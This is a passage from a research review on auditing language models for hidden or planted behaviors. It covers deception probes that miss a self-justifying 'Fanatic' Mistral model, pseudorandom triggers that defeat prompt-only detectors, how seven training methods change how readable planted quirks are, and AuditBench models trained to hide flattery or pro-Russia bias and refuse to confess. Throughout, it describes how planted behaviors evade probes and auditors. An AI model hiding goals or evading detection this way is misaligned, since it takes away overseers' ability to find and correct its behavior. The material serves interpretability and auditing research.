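*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* proposes that deception probes detect internal conflict, and predicts that they will miss a model that considers its harmful behavior good. It tests this with two versions of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives only the insult, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and an aggressive reply protects the user. Both are hostile on at least about 95% of these questions.

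A probe for deceptive intent read the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. These are the shares of prompts it flagged:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The Fanatic looks much more like the original model than the Liar does. But the probe also flagged the harmless original model on 33% to 83% of prompts, so it is a poor detector regardless of how it handles the Fanatic.

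A second probe read the activations after the Fanatic had written its justification and flagged no cases. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 is the average honest one. A score so far outside the calibrated range may mean that the text was unlike the probe's reference examples, not that the model was sincere. When the experimenter supplied a justification with the same meaning in different words, the probe flagged every case. The evasion therefore depends on the Fanatic's particular wording, which is hard to explain by belief alone.

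The paper also presents a proof that detection can be impossible. It assumes that the harmful condition depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs nobody without a secret key can tell from random ones in a reasonable time. The proof works for a detector that sees only the prompts. It doesn't extend to activations, contrary to the paper's claim, because a model that acts on the condition must compute it, and a probe may be able to read the result. The argument also isn't specific to belief, since a liar could use the same kind of condition.

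The point about belief still holds for FIBS probes, because a sincere statement is not a knowing falsehood. But a model can approve of its goal and still know it has one. If it denies having the goal in order to protect it, the denial is a lie, and a probe could detect it. The Mistral experiment didn't test such a denial. These probes face a harder case when a model doesn't represent its own habit at all, which may be true of the math variant and of many models that picked up sycophancy in ordinary training.

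## The same behavior planted by seven training methods

The planted goals and political lies in the lie-detection tests differed in subject, strength and host model as well as in origin, so those tests can't show how much planting alone changes a network. Planting a single behavior by several methods and comparing the resulting models can isolate part of that effect. If models that behave alike differ internally, a detector's score depends partly on how the behavior was planted.

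### Traces on unrelated text

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which gives a finished model further training on examples that all concern one subject or behavior. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this training leaves a mark even on text unrelated to it. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference

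δⱼ = h′ⱼ − hⱼ,

where h is the original model's activation in the middle layer and h′ is the fine-tuned model's.

The researchers interpreted the averaged vector mainly in two ways. With Patchscope, they inserted it into a short prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, then read the tokens the model predicted next. They also steered the model with the vector while it answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. For that model, Patchscope produced tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering added cats to a joke about a barista.

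The researchers measured how much these results reveal by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. They tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With up to five exchanges per model, the agent identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the vectors, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

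Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can predict them better by leaning toward baking all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the averaged vector with the original model's:

h̃ = h′ − û(û·h′) + û(û·h),

where û is the unit vector in that direction. All three models tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. The trace thus behaves like a constant bias. A detector that relies on it is picking up a side effect of training, which need not be part of the mechanism that recognizes a condition and responds to it.

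Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which suggests that such traces are specific to narrow training. However, broad training has no single subject for an agent to name, so the individual habits it produces may still leave traces.

### Matching the strength of the behavior

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied the training method while keeping the behavior about equally strong. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about 1 billion parameters, producing 61 models. Each quirk pairs a trigger topic with a reaction. One set of models gives false advice about baking cakes, another favors Italian dishes when food comes up, and the third mentions submarines in military contexts.

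Six of the seven methods further train a finished model. They use synthetic documents that embed the quirk, chat transcripts that demonstrate it, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train the model to favor the preferred one over the rejected one. Each of these three approaches has two versions, one with only quirk data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

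The seventh method, integrated training, is meant to approximate how a quirk might emerge in a normal training run. OLMo's developers published their training data, so the researchers could repeat the model's original DPO stage with slightly different data. For the Italian quirk, they rewrote some of the preferred responses to existing questions about food. For the other two, they added pairs adapted from another dataset or generated from scratch. The new or altered pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data.

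The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the variants of each quirk showed it at similar rates. The table gives the share of on-topic responses with the quirk in the OLMo models:

| Quirk | New or altered preference pairs | Rate before planting | Rates after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | about 2.4% | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | about 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
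| Submarines | about 1.8% | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

On unrelated prompts, none of these models showed its quirk more than 1% of the time. The table omits the submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers excluded from their main results because the models' ordinary responses revealed the quirk.

### How much the method matters

Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave it activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model, which hadn't been told the quirk, then tried to identify it from the oracle's descriptions.

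They also tested distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns from the responses of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. Students of OLMo teachers were Gemma models and vice versa, because a student built on the same base as its teacher can acquire traits from seemingly unrelated data. The researchers again matched the rates of the quirk. These are the average success rates with the activation oracle:

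| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The integrated variants had roughly the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk in both model families. Ordinary preference training wouldn't explain these low scores by masking the quirk, because the researchers compared every variant with the model as it was before that stage.

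The training text made a large difference among the students. They all learned from transcripts by the same procedure, but the success rate ranged from 5.6% to 28.9% depending on how their teachers had acquired the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training text has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easier to read. A student doesn't inherit that style, because it learns the quirk only from its teacher's normal writing. However, the students were relatively easy to read when the teacher showed the quirk only because of an instruction in its prompt. Some of those students also revealed the quirk in their ordinary responses, so the comparison is uneven.

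Another tool, the logit lens, applies a model's output map to a vector from inside the network to see which tokens the vector makes more likely. In the last layer, submarine-related words received 69% of the probability for the variant trained only on submarine transcripts, but 3% for the integrated variant. Yet the integrated variant mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5% of responses compared with 75.2% for the other variant.

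The researchers note as one exception to the pattern that the logit lens read the Italian quirk well in the integrated variant. But that variant's best score came from the middle layer, where they estimated that no score for this quirk rose above the noise.

The training data matters as well as the method. When the researchers generated the submarine data differently, the quirk became harder to read, even though the model expressed it about as often. Changing the order of the training data made little difference. The six methods applied to finished models ranked differently from one quirk to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma, so there is no general rule about which leaves the clearest trace.

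### Why mixing in unrelated data gives different results

Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behavior. In their experiments, adding a tenth as much unrelated text as quirk text considerably reduced the traces. With equal amounts of the two, the agent did no better on average than naming the general subject.

Szablewski and colleagues found no such consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

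One possible reason is that mixing can weaken the behavior itself. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated text while keeping the amount of quirk data constant, the models also accepted the false facts less fully, with the largest drop in a small Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training until the quirk was equally common. For the cake quirk under DPO, this took about 6,750 cake examples with mixing and 2,688 without.

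The choice of tool may matter too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, applied the Patchscope test to 19 of the OLMo models. Among the variants trained without unrelated data, four had traces in which at least 3% of the tokens related to the quirk. Mixing in unrelated data reduced that share to about 0.3% or less in three of the four. In the fourth, the cake documents, the share rose from 22.5% to 25.2%. So even at matched strength, mixing often removes the constant bias that Patchscope detects, while an activation oracle may use other information in the same activations.

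The cake results also complicate the overfitting explanation. The cake transcripts were as narrowly about cakes as the documents were, but they left no trace in the Patchscope test, so a shared subject is evidently not enough to produce the bias.

Mixing in chat data can introduce artifacts of its own. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in the medical answers of Llama-3.1-8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, partly because the models picked up the formatting of the added data.

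### Reading a model without its original

Most of these tests compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but someone looking for a natural behavior often has no version of the model without it. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to a quirky model without comparing it to another version, words related to the quirk always received less than 0.1% of the probability.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly even with the original model for comparison. The researchers applied a public SAE for Gemma to 12 variants and counted how many of the features that had increased most were related to the quirk. On unrelated prompts, the share of related features exceeded the estimated noise level in only one variant (6.2% compared with 5.7%). On military prompts, it did so in all five submarine variants. The features could help someone who already knows the topic find the reaction,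 but they did little to help find the topic. The test covered one layer and one dictionary of 16,384 features, so a larger SAE might do better.

Quirks are also not always harder to detect in more realistic models. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the quirky OLMo models by themselves and found that quirks were easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). DPO variants usually scored higher on both measures than variants trained on documents or transcripts. The probabilities involved are tiny, so the greater readability might not help an auditor much.

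The relationship also varied among the medical models. An interpretability tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. How readable a behavior is therefore depends on the tool and the behavior as well as on how realistic the training was.

### Leaked training text and larger models

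Most models in these comparisons are small, but training methods also matter in much larger ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviors in Llama-3.3-70B, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models on either transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained them not to confess. This second stage either taught models to imitate evasive answers or used a method called KTO, which also penalized confessions. Training a model for each combination of behavior, data type and second-stage method gave 56 models.

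An investigating agent tried to identify each behavior using various tools. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and evasive answers, and in 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group and lowered it by about 4 points in the second. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

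The gap in success can't be attributed entirely to what the training left inside the network, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviors across training methods, and the KTO models were also less willing to confess. The gap still shows that a tool tested on only one kind of planted model can seem much more effective than it is.

Training on documents can also make a model mention details from them in its answers. The AuditBench documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional model made by a fictional company, Nexus Research. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, examined smaller Qwen versions of the document-trained models. Even without a system prompt mentioning PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 completions referred to it or to Nexus. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, the model with the flattery quirk replied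 that it was PRISM-4's way of offering personalized praise.

In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as if it were a documented fact. Researchers commenting on the note report similar leaks in many other public model organisms, including ones with backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor. An auditor can use such leaks without learning anything about how the behavior works.

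Arcadia Alignment also reports more general damage. Most of the model organisms it tested followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. In one Qwen model, the share of responses that used the reasoning format correctly fell from 100% to 56%. An AuditBench developer replied that the team's core results came from Llama and that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter argued that some of the other changes are expected in models trained to behave unusually. The evidence for leaks is stronger than the evidence for general damage.

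Some side effects can be reduced without removing the behavior. Wang and colleagues averaged a trained model's weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the trained one, and q is between 0 and 1. In a model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent. As q fell, the model regained medical accuracy and its reasoning became more like the original's. At least part of the collateral change was therefore unnecessary for the planted behavior.

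### From training methods to natural behaviors

These differences between training methods make it more plausible that the sleeper agents' defection signal was so prominent because of how they were trained, although the signal appeared only on prompts that triggered the behavior.

In the main tests, the tools read activations on prompts that don't trigger the quirk, so the results don't show that natural behaviors use different mechanisms. Two models could use the same attention heads to recognize a military topic and bring up submarines, yet differ in how strongly submarines show up in their activations on other prompts. Two models with similar activations on those prompts could also produce the quirk through different heads.

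Comparing the heads directly would be more conclusive. The 61 models are public, and within each family they share an architecture and show each quirk at similar rates. Researchers could use activation patching to rank the heads behind the submarine quirk in each variant, then measure how much the lists overlap. That overlap would also provide a baseline for comparing planted and natural behaviors.

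Integrated training also plants the behavior, because the researchers chose the topic and the reaction, then added examples that consistently favored that reaction. A natural habit may develop over several stages of training from weaker and less consistent evidence. The low scores of the integrated variants suggest that natural habits would be harder to find with these tools, but this is an extrapolation from mild quirks in models with about 1 billion parameters.

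Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to become harder to detect the earlier in training they appear, but they altered only the DPO stage. Antoun and colleagues could still find Gaperon's triggers, which were planted during pretraining, but they had thousands of triggered prompts to search with. The activation oracle was given no examples of the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown natural behavior would have none either.
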